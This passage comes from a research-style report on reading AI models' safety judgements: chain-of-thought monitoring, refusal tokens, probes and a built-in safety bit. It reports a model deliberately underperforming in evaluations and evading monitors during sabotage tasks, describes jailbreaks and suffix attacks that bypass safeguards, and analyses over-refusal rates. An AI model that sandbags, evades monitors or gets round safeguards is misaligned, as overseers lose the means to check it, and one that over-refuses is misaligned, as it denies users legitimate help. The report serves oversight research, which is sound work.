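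This limitation has since weakened. OpenAI tested how often models followed instructions to alter their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

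Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so a model can behave better while becoming harder to inspect.

The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures, how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Better next-token prediction and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over what the model writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies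 would extend Astra's looped architecture until a model's reasoning steps were completely unreadable.

The first measure is probably more important for refusals. Llama 2 refused nearly all of XSTest's unsafe prompts without writing any reasoning, so models can make at least the simpler safety judgements entirely in their activations. Inspectors still need internal methods, such as the harm score, to read judgements that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI likewise concludes from the Astra results that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought.

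### Written reasoning as a readout

Written reasoning is easy to read, but it usually has no designated place for the safety judgement. SInternal comes closer by using a fixed closing sentence with a predefined meaning. But the model learned to write that sentence when asked to check an existing answer, so it isn't a standard part of the model's reasoning about a new request.

There is good evidence that a model's reasoning can affect its answer. H-CoT supplies reasoning that favours compliance, and it succeeded in every test against the untrained DeepSeek models. It is less certain that safety reasoning prevents harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues found that when the SInternal model's reasoning included a check on the safety of its own response, the answer was safe 99.2% of the time. This could mean that the check prevented harmful answers, or that the model wrote checks mainly when it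 was already going to refuse. The original model wrote such a check in only 16% of cases, but its answer was safe every time it did. Researchers could separate the two explanations by deleting the check or reversing its conclusion, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the answer changes.

The same experiment shows that the written check doesn't account for every safe answer. The SInternal model wrote a check in 50.4% of cases but gave a safe answer in 78.8%, so more than a third of its safe answers came without one. Something else must have produced them, perhaps other parts of the reasoning or a judgement that the model never wrote down. Financial Express also reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, only commands to software tools.

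Written reasoning has an advantage over a probe or a safety bit because it can show which feature of the request mattered. An inspector can then test that explanation. Suppose a model refuses the Python question and its reasoning refers to violence against an animal. The inspector could add that Python is a programming language and ask again. If the model now answers, the misunderstanding probably caused the refusal. If it still refuses and its reasoning refers to a different rule, the first explanation was probably wrong.

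## Refusal tokens and the safety bit: signals built into the model

Written reasoning rarely has a fixed place for the safety judgement, so an inspector has to search the text for it. A developer can create one by reserving a token or an internal variable for the judgement and training the model to use it. The simplest version is a token at the start of every answer.

### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added a "refuse" token and a "respond" token to a model's vocabulary. They put the refuse token in front of every training answer that was a refusal and the respond token in front of every other answer. They then used supervised fine-tuning on the base version of Llama 3 8B. The probability that the model learns to assign has two factors:

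P(token and answer | request) = P(token | request) × P(answer | request, token)

The first factor makes the model a classifier of requests. The second lets the token influence the answer, because the token is already in the input when the model writes the answer.

A developer can also override the model's choice of token by setting a threshold *T* between 0 and 1. The system then writes the refuse token whenever that token's probability exceeds *T*. If the probability is 0.3, the system writes the respond token at a threshold of 0.5 and the refuse token at a threshold of 0.1. Without such a token, a developer who wants a more cautious model usually has to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain the model.

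In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, a novel by H. G. Wells. With a low threshold, the model starts its reply with the refuse token and corrects the mistake, while with a high threshold it starts with the respond token and gives the year as 1952. The correction counts as a refusal because "refusal" here covers any reply that declines to answer the question as asked. The more compliant reply is worse in this case because it leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

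The training data combined ordinary conversations with about 10,000 refusals from the CoCoNot dataset, which also supplied some of Olmo 3's safety examples. Some versions also included about 1,000 contrast examples, which are acceptable requests that resemble the refused ones. The table shows how the models did on CoCoNot's test questions without any threshold.

| Training data | Tokens | F1 for refusals | Acceptable requests refused |
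|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | None | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals only | Refuse and respond | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | None | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | Refuse and respond | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| Refusals and contrast examples | Five refuse tokens and respond | 0.935 | 11.6% |

The contrast examples reduced over-refusal more than the tokens did, and the tokens reduced it only when the data included contrast examples. Even then the benefit depended on the model. In Mistral, adding the tokens raised over-refusal from 12.1% to 14.5%.

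#### A token for each kind of reason

Each of the five refuse tokens in the last row stands for a different reason to refuse: the request is unsafe, is incomplete, has no definite answer, exceeds the model's abilities, or treats the model as a person. Each token has its own probability, so a developer can make the model stricter about one kind of request without changing how it handles the others.

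Jain and colleagues set a threshold of 0.1 for two of the five tokens. The refusal rate rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for requests that treat the model as a person, and from 85.6% to 93.6% for requests without a definite answer. Over-refusal hardly changed, at 11.9%. With a single refuse token, the same threshold raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 22.8%. The team chose the thresholds using the test questions, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

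The categories overlap. A request for stock tips could be unsafe, need live prices the model can't look up, or ask for an opinion the model doesn't have. The model often assigned one of the other refusal tokens to requests in the "person" category, and blocking the "person" token had little effect on how often it refused them.

A category token comes closer to explaining a refusal than a plain refuse token does. If the safety token came before a refusal of the Python question, an inspector could tell that the model had not classed the question as a request it was unable to carry out, such as stopping a program on the user's computer. The token still wouldn't show whether the word "kill" contributed to the refusal.

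#### When the token and the answer disagree

Training makes the model likely to refuse after the refuse token, but the architecture doesn't force it to, and sometimes it doesn't refuse. The table shows how an AI judge classified the answers that followed each token on CoCoNot's test questions.

| Token | Refusals | Answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 | 2.8% |
| Respond | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

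The model refused about one time in seven after the respond token, so an inspector could not treat that token as a guarantee of an answer. Many of the 29 mismatches after the refuse token came from requests that treat the model as a person. When asked for its opinion on climate change, for example, the model replied that it had no opinions and then summarised the scientific consensus. The judge also made mistakes, mostly by counting such qualified replies as answers when they were refusals under the scoring rules. These errors would make the count of 29 too high and the count of 46 mismatches after the respond token too low.

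Jain and colleagues also switched the refuse token off, so that every answer began with the respond token. The refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 90.5% to 63.5%, and from 88.5% to 72.5% in the version with five refuse tokens. Most refusals of these prompts remained, so refusals did not depend entirely on the token.

The training data can explain this. Every refusal in it followed both a request that called for refusal and a refuse token. The two cues always agreed, so the model never had to learn which one to follow when they conflict.

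The token's probability is also an unreliable predictor of how often the model refuses. The average gap between the predicted and actual refusal rates was 0.27, and a standard correction reduced it only to 0.23. The tokens did make the model more consistent. Out of five replies generated for each question, all five were of the same type for 87% of questions with the tokens, compared with 81% without them.

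The model also learns the signal by imitation, in supervised fine-tuning, not from preference training. In an early trial without the tokens, the team added about 2,000 refusals of time-sensitive questions to the training data. The model then refused 66.8% of such questions when the refusals were in the fine-tuning data and 21.6% when they were in the DPO data, so the team concentrated on supervised fine-tuning.

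### SafeSwitch

Developers can also use probes to decide when to make a refusal more likely. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeSwitch, which reads a model's activations with two probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. If the product of the two exceeds 0.5, the system adds extra weights to the model's final step, which make a refusal with an explanation more likely. With estimates of 0.9 for harm and 0.2 for compliance, the product is 0.18 and the system does nothing, since the model will probably refuse anyway. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with SORRY-Bench's harmful requests fell from 58.1% to 6.6%, but the score on harmless requests that look harmful also fell, from 73.5% to 62.5%. The extra weights had been trained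 on refusals of SORRY-Bench requests. With weights trained only on another collection, compliance was 29.6%. The probes also misjudge some requests, such as questions about crime in games and films.

### The Safe Transformer

Feng and colleagues object that SafeSwitch's probe is separate from the model, so someone could remove it and leave the model working as before. Their own design, the Safe Transformer, puts the switch inside the network. They started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which already refused some harmful requests, and inserted new components halfway up its stack of layers. A request passes through the finished model in five steps:

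1. **Lower layers.** The first half of the original layers processes the request as before.
2. **Encoder.** A new attention block reads the activations at every token. In the original model, a token's activations can reflect only the text before it. The encoder also uses the text after it, so its output at "kill" can reflect the words "a Python process".
3. **Code.** A linear layer turns the encoder's output into a safety score and several other numbers. The safety bit, *s*, is 1 for "safe" if the score is above zero and 0 for "unsafe" otherwise. The other numbers yield the unsupervised bits, *u*, which have no assigned meaning.
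4. **Adapter.** Another attention block combines the code with the activations from the lower layers.
5. **Upper layers.** The remaining original layers, with small trained adjustments, produce the answer.

In automatic mode, the system computes one value of *s* for the whole request from either the score at the last token or the average over all tokens. In manual mode, an operator sets *s*.

#### Training the bit and its effect separately

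In the first stage, Feng and colleagues froze the original model and trained the encoder and the linear layer to classify 36,000 prompts. They labelled 18,000 everyday instructions from a version of Alpaca as safe. They took the other 18,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and labelled a prompt unsafe if the dataset contained at least one unsafe answer to it. This criterion is rough because a model can give an unsafe answer to a harmless question. The two collections also differ in subject and wording, so the classifier could separate them partly by features unrelated to harm.

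It separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly when tested on new prompts from the same two collections. Safe prompts had an average safety score of about 17 and unsafe ones about −14, both far from the boundary at zero.

The first stage also discourages the bits *u* from carrying information about the request. If a bit has probability *p* of being 1, the training loss includes the penalty

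log 2 + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 0.5 and rises to about 0.69 as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty is lowest when each bit is equally likely to take either value.

The second stage trains the adapter and the upper layers to follow *s*. Feng and colleagues used each of 9,000 harmless instructions twice, once with a helpful answer and *s* = 1, and once with a stock refusal and *s* = 0. For example, a question about the benefits of data visualisation tools appears with a full answer and with "This is something I cannot assist with." Because the request is the same both times, the model has to rely on the bit to choose the reply. Jain and colleagues' data lacked such pairs, which may be why their model still refused so many requests when they switched the refuse token off.

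The second stage does not use the encoder's classification, because the team sets *s* by hand. The bit therefore gets its label, "safe" or "unsafe", from one dataset and its effect on the answer from another. Feng and colleagues suggest using paired data in the same way to train switches between C and Python code, or between formal and casual writing.

#### Forcing the bit to 0 or 1

The table shows the results on XSTest. The second row is for the original model after the team fine-tuned it on the same helpful answers without adding the new components.

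| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned without a safety bit | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Safe Transformer, *s* set automatically | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Safe Transformer, *s* forced to 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Safe Transformer, *s* forced to 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |

The forced settings let us trace most of the over-refusal to the classifier. In automatic mode, the model failed to help with 168 of the 250 safe prompts, but with *s* forced to 1, it failed with only 12. The classifier must therefore have labelled at least about 156 of the safe prompts unsafe, although it had made almost no mistakes on prompts like those in its training data. Feng and colleagues blame the narrow range of that data. Contrast examples like Jain and colleagues' might help, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

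With *s* forced to 1, the model still refused nearly as many unsafe prompts as the original model. Its old refusal behaviour remained alongside the bit because the second stage of training contained no harmful requests, and so did not train the model to stop refusing them.

The flow of information through the network also allows this. When the model writes an answer, the system picks the bits *u* at random, so they contain no information about the request. Feng and colleagues asked for the capital of France with ten different random settings of *u* and got the same answer each time. The question must have reached the upper layers through the lower layers' activations, which the adapter receives along with the code. The original model's information about harm can take the same route.

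The information bottleneck limits what the code contains but doesn't force all information through the code. The abstract describes *u* as encoding semantic content, but the team found in its own test that these bits mainly affect style. Ten settings gave nine different answers to a request for health tips and six to a request to describe photosynthesis.

An inspector therefore can't assume that the model will answer when *s* = 1. If the model still refuses, the refusal comes from the older mechanism, and the inspector needs other tools to study it, such as refusal directions or attribution graphs.

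#### What the bit records

The bit is the output of a new classifier that Feng and colleagues trained on labelled prompts, so it doesn't show what the original model learned from its safety training. The original model refused 84 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, while the Safe Transformer in automatic mode refused 199. This difference alone doesn't prove that, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. The encoder might use information about harm that was already in the lower layers, but it was trained to match the dataset's labels, not the original model's judgement. A developer can't use *s* to find out why Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused something before the modification.

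The safety bit also combines judging a prompt harmful with refusing it, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate in other models. In their reply-inversion test, a model answers "Certainly" if it judges the prompt harmful. A Safe Transformer that labelled the prompt unsafe would have to refuse, so it couldn't give that answer.

The system also sets *s* before the answer begins and keeps the same value for every token. If a request looks harmless but the answer turns out to be harmful, *s* remains 1. The probe in Anthropic's screening system, by contrast, updates its score as the model writes the answer.

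#### The Python question again

The Safe Transformer refuses the question "How can I kill a Python process?" Feng and colleagues attribute this to the word "kill", which the classifier treats as a sign of danger regardless of context. The encoder could have used the words after "kill", but its training data seems not to have taught it to.

The bit does help to diagnose this refusal. An inspector can see that *s* is 0, set it to 1 and ask again. If the model now answers, the classifier's verdict caused the refusal, not the older mechanism. An inspector could not run this check on Llama 2's reply to the same question, because Llama 2 has no safety bit.

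But *s* would be 0 whether the classifier had misread the whole request or reacted to a single word, so the inspector would still have to test other wordings. The refusal text would not help, because the model learned to follow *s* = 0 with one of 12 stock sentences, none of which gives a reason.

#### Attacks and lost abilities

Feng and colleagues tested the model on three sets of harmful questions, each asked plainly and with three kinds of jailbreak. The table shows the average attack success rates, with *s* computed from the last token.

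| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned without a safety bit | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 27.3% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| DangerousQA | 17.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| CatQA | 28.1% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Average | 24.1% | 16.6% | 2.2% |

The abstract gives the attack success rate as 0 to 0.7%, but the rate was that low for only nine of the 12 combinations of test set and wording. On AdversarialQA, it was 2.8% for plain questions and 2.4% for a jailbreak that asks the model to reason step by step. When the attack added a suffix to the question, the rate was 20.4%, or 18.6% with the averaged score, compared with 5.8% for the model fine-tuned without a safety bit. Feng and colleagues suggest that the suffix shifts the safety score. Once the score crosses zero, only the model's old refusal behaviour can prevent a harmful answer.

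The low rates elsewhere are less impressive than they look, because the same classifier also labelled most of XSTest's safe prompts unsafe.

The new components also made the model worse at other tasks. Its score fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Feng and colleagues point out that the training data contained no mathematics, but that can't fully explain the drop on GSM8K, because the model fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the new components still scored 33.6%. They tested only this one-billion-parameter model, so it isn't known whether the drops would be smaller in a larger one.

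### Concept-bottleneck language models

One bit can't show why a request is unsafe, but a developer could reserve variables for many concepts, such as violence, medicine and computer programs. A concept-bottleneck model estimates how strongly each named concept is present and computes its output from those estimates. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied this design to a language model for proteins. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used it to build text classifiers and text generators. They report that users can identify harmful content from the neurons that represent the concepts, and can steer the output with them.

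The approach now works at a larger scale. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The team built an automatic system to label the model's training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict both the text and these labels. It also learned about three times as many unknown concepts, which have no labels and cover what the named ones miss.

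The concept layer comes just before the model chooses a word. It expresses the final activations as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, which is whatever remains. The next step is linear, so each word's score splits exactly into the same parts:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

In an invented example, the score for a refusal's first word is 3.0. A violence concept adds 2.0, a programming concept subtracts 0.5, the unknown concepts add 1.2 and the residual adds 0.3. An inspector could see that the violence concept contributed most.

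Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the score comes from concepts by dividing the absolute size of the known and unknown parts by the absolute size of all three. In the example, this is (1.5 + 1.2)/3.0 = 0.9, although named concepts account for only half of the total. Steerling-8B averages 0.876. Because this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, it doesn't measure how much of the model's output people could put into words. The unknown concepts and the residual may include influences that nobody has named, much as the old refusals remained alongside the safety bit.

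The names can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues call this concept leakage and give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Changing the variable would have exactly the effect that the breakdown predicts, but its label would mislead an inspector. Similarly, a "violence" variable might respond to the word "kill" in a programming question. An AI judge rated how well the words promoted by each of Steerling's concepts match the concept's label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

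The interpretable design has smaller drawbacks here than in the Safe Transformer. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of the parameters, and Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used two to 16 times as much computing power. But Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The breakdown covers only the last step, so it shows which concepts made a word more likely, but not how the layers below produced those concepts.

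Steerling's training offers another way to trace an answer to words in the request. The model learned by filling in hidden words, so it has a trained representation of a missing word. In an ordinary model, blanking out part of a request creates an unfamiliar input, which could itself change the answer. With a model like Steerling, an inspector could hide "kill" in the Python question and measure how far the score for a refusal's first word drops. A large drop would show that the refusal depended on "kill".

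## Arguments for and against an explicit safety signal

A developer who wants to add a refusal token or a safety bit needs a reason to prefer it to the other ways of inspecting a model. The case that Feng and colleagues make for their safety bit depends on five premises, some of which they state and some of which they assume:

1. The people responsible for a model need to know what it judged, refusal by refusal.
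2. Preference training doesn't give them this information.
3. A built-in signal reflects the judgement that governs the model's behaviour.
4. The signal stays accurate once people rely on it.
5. The benefits exceed the costs.

Someone could accept the first two arguments and still prefer a probe or a separate classifier, so the case for building the signal into the model depends mostly on the other three.

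### Whether tests of behaviour are enough

A developer could object that testing a model's behaviour is enough. Paired prompts like those in XSTest can reveal which words trigger wrong refusals, and Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal by editing training examples without looking inside the model.

Wang and colleagues reply that behavioural tests certify only snapshots of a system. They worry that an agent able to modify how it learns might pass every test today while becoming harder to correct later. But they call methods such as RLHF highly effective for fixed models, so their argument doesn't easily apply to an assistant whose weights stay the same between releases. A safety bit wouldn't address their concern either, because it also describes only the current model. They propose, among other things, giving an agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes.

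Individual cases provide a better argument for the first premise. A test measures how often a model refuses a type of request, but an investigator may need to explain one refusal that has already happened. Asking the model again may not reproduce it. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the model without refusal tokens was asked each question five times, and for 19% of questions it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If the system had stored a safety signal with each response, the investigator could look up the value recorded for that refusal.

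The first premise is much stronger for repairing a model than for overturning its decisions. A reviewer needs only the request, the answer and the policy to decide whether a refusal was wrong. Anyone who knows some programming, for example, can see that the model should have answered the Python question. The internal judgement matters more to a developer who has to prevent the next wrong refusal, because a model that misjudges harm needs a different repair from one that judges correctly and refuses anyway.

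### Reading the activations afterwards

The second premise is true of the training objective, since the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers. But training doesn't need to supply a signal if the model already has one that an outsider can read. *Any-Depth Alignment* argues that the tokens introducing the assistant's reply carry the model's own safety assessment. In its tests, these tokens separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than the last token of the answer's content did. Zhao and colleagues' harm score needed only about 200 labelled examples.

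Defenders of a built-in signal can reply that tools that read a model's activations need labels, depend on which prompts the researcher contrasts, and may stop working when the developer updates the model. Duan (2026) tested the last objection in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, freezing the probes, and applying them to versions of the same models after 12 kinds of update.

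Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, above a randomly chosen negative one. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The table shows each kind of probe's results across all updates.

| What the probe detects | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
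|---|---|---|
| Private information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful prompts | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 7.9% | 0% |

The last row is weaker evidence that refusals can be monitored than the probe's name suggests. Duan trained that probe to separate XSTest's safe prompts from its unsafe ones, so its labels describe the prompts, not what the model did. It also had the smallest dataset. The probe for harmful prompts in general became unreliable more than four times as often.

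#### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A probe can become unusable even if its AUC stays the same. Suppose a company flags every prompt that scores above 3. Of 100 harmless prompts, one scores above 3 and another 14 score between 2 and 3. An update then adds 1 to every score. The order of the prompts hasn't changed, so the AUC is the same, but the company now flags 15 harmless prompts instead of one.

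Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a model can change how often a frozen safety probe flags harmless prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then made 18 comparisons using public model updates. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a company that checked only the AUC would have missed these changes.

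Both faults are easy to repair. Duan used unlabelled text to fit a formula that maps the updated model's activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases in a targeted test, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information without destroying it. Shire and Kim restored the false alarm rate by scoring stored harmless prompts on the new model and choosing a new threshold. A developer may need both repairs, because when Shire and Kim realigned activations with one common method, the false alarm rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

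It isn't clear that a built-in signal avoids these problems. Feng and colleagues' bit needed far more labelled prompts than Zhao and colleagues' harm score, and it depends just as much on the contrast between the two datasets its prompts came from. If a developer later fine-tuned the layers below the bit, its encoder would receive unfamiliar activations, much as a frozen probe would. Feng and colleagues did not test the bit after an update.

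Preference training leaves a gap, but a developer can fill much of it later with a probe and some routine maintenance. Any advantage of a built-in signal must come from a closer connection to the model's behaviour.

### One judgement or two

Feng and colleagues claim this advantage for the safety bit, writing that the bottleneck "forces the model to condition on it". Their results support the claim in only one direction, because the model's older safety judgement still leads to refusals when the bit is set to "safe".

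Researchers studying concept-bottleneck models have identified two ways a labelled variable can fail to account for an output. The variable may carry information that its label doesn't cover, or information may reach the output without passing through the variable.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of the first problem, called task leakage, as follows:

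*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *C* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* is the model's variable for it, and *Y* is the label the model has to predict. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, *C* might be whether a request concerns medicine, and *Y* whether it should be refused. If *C* provides 0.1 bits of information about *Y* and the model's medicine variable *Ĉ* provides 0.6, the variable must also contain other information relevant to refusal. An inspector who saw a high medicine score before a refusal could wrongly conclude that the model refused because the topic was medical.

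*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also makes interventions less reliable, since changing the variable changes the unnamed information along with the concept. It describes models that limit the problem by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before using it. The safety bit has the same protection, because a variable with two values can hold at most one bit of information. But that information might not be about safety, since the bit could respond only to the word "kill".

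Rounding also doesn't fix the second problem. The Safe Transformer has a bypass by design, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes as a direct route by which information can influence a prediction. The paper concludes that predicting concepts accurately doesn't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

A developer could try to remove the older judgement so that only the bit controlled refusals. This would make the bit easier to inspect, but its mistakes would do more harm, because the older judgement is a backup when an attack makes the bit wrongly read "safe". Feng and colleagues do not discuss this trade-off, which applies to any signal that replaces a model's existing safeguards.

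#### Training the model to stay readable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) suggests a way to make a model more readable without adding a switch. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to a model's activations during training. Each predicts a chosen fact, such as whether a certain word is present, and training adjusts the model as well as the predictors. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

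Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with lists of 8 and 64 chosen words. Probes fitted after training reached an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 for the chosen words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. A developer might use the same method to keep information about harm readable by probes.

However, the predictors learn from outside labels. If the labels recorded which requests people consider harmful, RECAP would keep that information readable, but this wouldn't make the model use it, and the model might still refuse for some other reason. RECAP could therefore make probes easier to build without showing that they detect the judgement behind a refusal.

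### When people start to rely on the signal

A safety signal that is accurate now may become inaccurate if developers train on it. A model rewarded for readings that show no harm can learn to produce them while still behaving unsafely. This happened in some of the experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), but in others behaviour improved and harm remained detectable.

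Researchers disagree about how far this danger extends. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability readings "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output.

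Byrnes agrees with both about the straightforward use of readings to train language models. He makes an exception for a brain-like design that stores beliefs and goals separately. In that design, a reading of the system's beliefs can change its goals but can't directly rewrite the beliefs. Today's language models have no such separation, so his exception doesn't apply to the safety bit.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more open to using model internals in training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to accept this for a model's answers but forbid it for its internals, and he wants experiments to settle the question. A commenter objected that developers need a detector they have kept out of training, because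 otherwise they can't tell whether a clean reading means that the model has improved or that its faults have become harder to see. Nanda replied that one reading method can fail while others still work. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a blog post from July 2026, takes a similar position. It mainly warns against training on every reliable method, which would leave developers with none for checking the model.

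The simplest precaution with a safety signal is to leave it out of the reward, much as OpenAI's guidelines hide written reasoning from graders. Bakker and Anwar give a further reason to do so, citing earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's verdicts sometimes brought only improvements that were limited or specific to that monitor.

This precaution still allows training the signal to be accurate, but not rewarding the model for a reading of "safe". Feng and colleagues, for example, trained their encoder to match each prompt's label, whether "safe" or "unsafe", so the training didn't favour either reading.

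A safety signal that controls the answer is hard to isolate from rewards for the answer. If a developer trained a whole Safe Transformer on user ratings and users disliked refusals, the model would get higher ratings when the bit read "safe". Training could then push the bit towards "safe" on borderline requests, even if nobody scored the bit itself. The developer could prevent this by freezing the encoder and the layers below it, as Feng and colleagues did in their second stage. The bit would then keep its original meaning, but it would also still make the same mistakes.

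Dingeto's experiments show why a developer should also test a signal with an independent probe. In a version with 512 chosen words, the predictors had a low training loss, yet new probes couldn't read the words from the model. The words were so rare that the predictors did well by always predicting "absent". A safety signal could fail in the same way. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a bit that always reads "safe" is right 99.9% of the time. Giving rare cases more weight solved the problem in Dingeto's tests.

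### Costs, contested questions and the switch

The Safe Transformer's explicit safety bit made it refuse too many harmless requests and perform worse at mathematics. Feng and colleagues expect more varied training data to help with both problems, but they also suspect that the bottleneck removes patterns the model needs for step-by-step reasoning. If so, the design would have to change as well as the data.

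Dingeto's results suggest that a model can keep information readable with little loss in prediction accuracy. With 64 chosen words and a low weight on the predictors, the language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. The uncertainty in that estimate included zero. With 512 words and a higher weight, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowered that probability by about 13% to 18%. A detailed vocabulary of reasons for refusal might therefore reduce accuracy more than a single signal would, although these tests used a very small model and ordinary words.

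#### Questions without an agreed answer

A safety bit also forces a yes-or-no answer to disputed questions, an objection that Feng and colleagues do not discuss. Assisted dying, for example, is lawful in some countries and a crime in others. Whoever labels the training prompts must still mark a request to explain how it works as safe or unsafe, and the bit then applies that label to every user. The label would also depend on whom the developer asked, since HH-RLHF's raters and LMArena's users differed over refusals.

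A graded score would avoid some of this, because the developer could publish it and let a hospital and a school set different thresholds. But a score of 0.5 could mean that half the raters objected to similar requests, or that the model could not tell what the user wanted. The first case calls for a policy decision, while in the second the model should ask the user what they meant. Categories could separate these cases, as Jain and colleagues' tokens distinguish unsafe requests from incomplete ones. Categories also make disagreements more specific, because people can argue about whether a request belongs in one, but somebody still has to decide which categories lead to a refusal.

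#### Who can set the switch

Others can misuse a model by setting the same variable that developers set to test it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the bit to "safe" bypasses the new safeguard. They consider this acceptable for research, since it requires direct access to the model's internals, and say that a deployed system would need access controls.

Access controls can work when a company runs the model on its own computers, but not when anyone can download the weights. The bit may add only modest danger in that case, because people with the weights can already weaken refusal through the activations, as Arditi and colleagues' experiments showed. The Safe Transformer also keeps its older refusals, which makes it harder to misuse than a model in which the bit alone controlled refusal.

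The opposite setting also carries a risk, because an operator could force the model to refuse requests on a lawful subject, and the user would see only a stock apology. If someone other than the operator could read logs of who changed the signal and when, this would be easier to detect than a hidden change to the weights.

### A separate classifier

A developer can have a second model check requests and answers instead of altering the main model. Duan notes that text classifiers are easier to reuse across models than probes, because they don't depend on one model's activations. The developer can keep the classifier when it replaces the main model. It can also revise the policy without retraining the main model, which is a considerable advantage on disputed questions.

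Feng and colleagues object that an outside filter separates "what the model knows" from "how it is constrained". The filter might block a model's answer even when the model has correctly classified the request as harmless.

Keeping a classifier separate from the main model can also be useful, because a classifier with different weaknesses may catch a harmful request that the main model misjudges. Anthropic intends its two-stage screening to work this way. The safety bit is also less different from an outside classifier than Feng and colleagues suggest, since its output can also conflict with the original model's judgement. The two differ mainly in where the component is placed and how directly it affects the answer.

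A text classifier has a more serious weakness when it is used to explain refusals. As Duan points out, it can't read the model's internal state before the answer. If the model refuses the Python question and the classifier rates the question harmless, the developer learns that the two disagree but not why the model refused. Even so, collecting such disagreements would be an easy way to find likely cases of over-refusal, which the developer could then examine with other tools.

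### Spreading safety through the network

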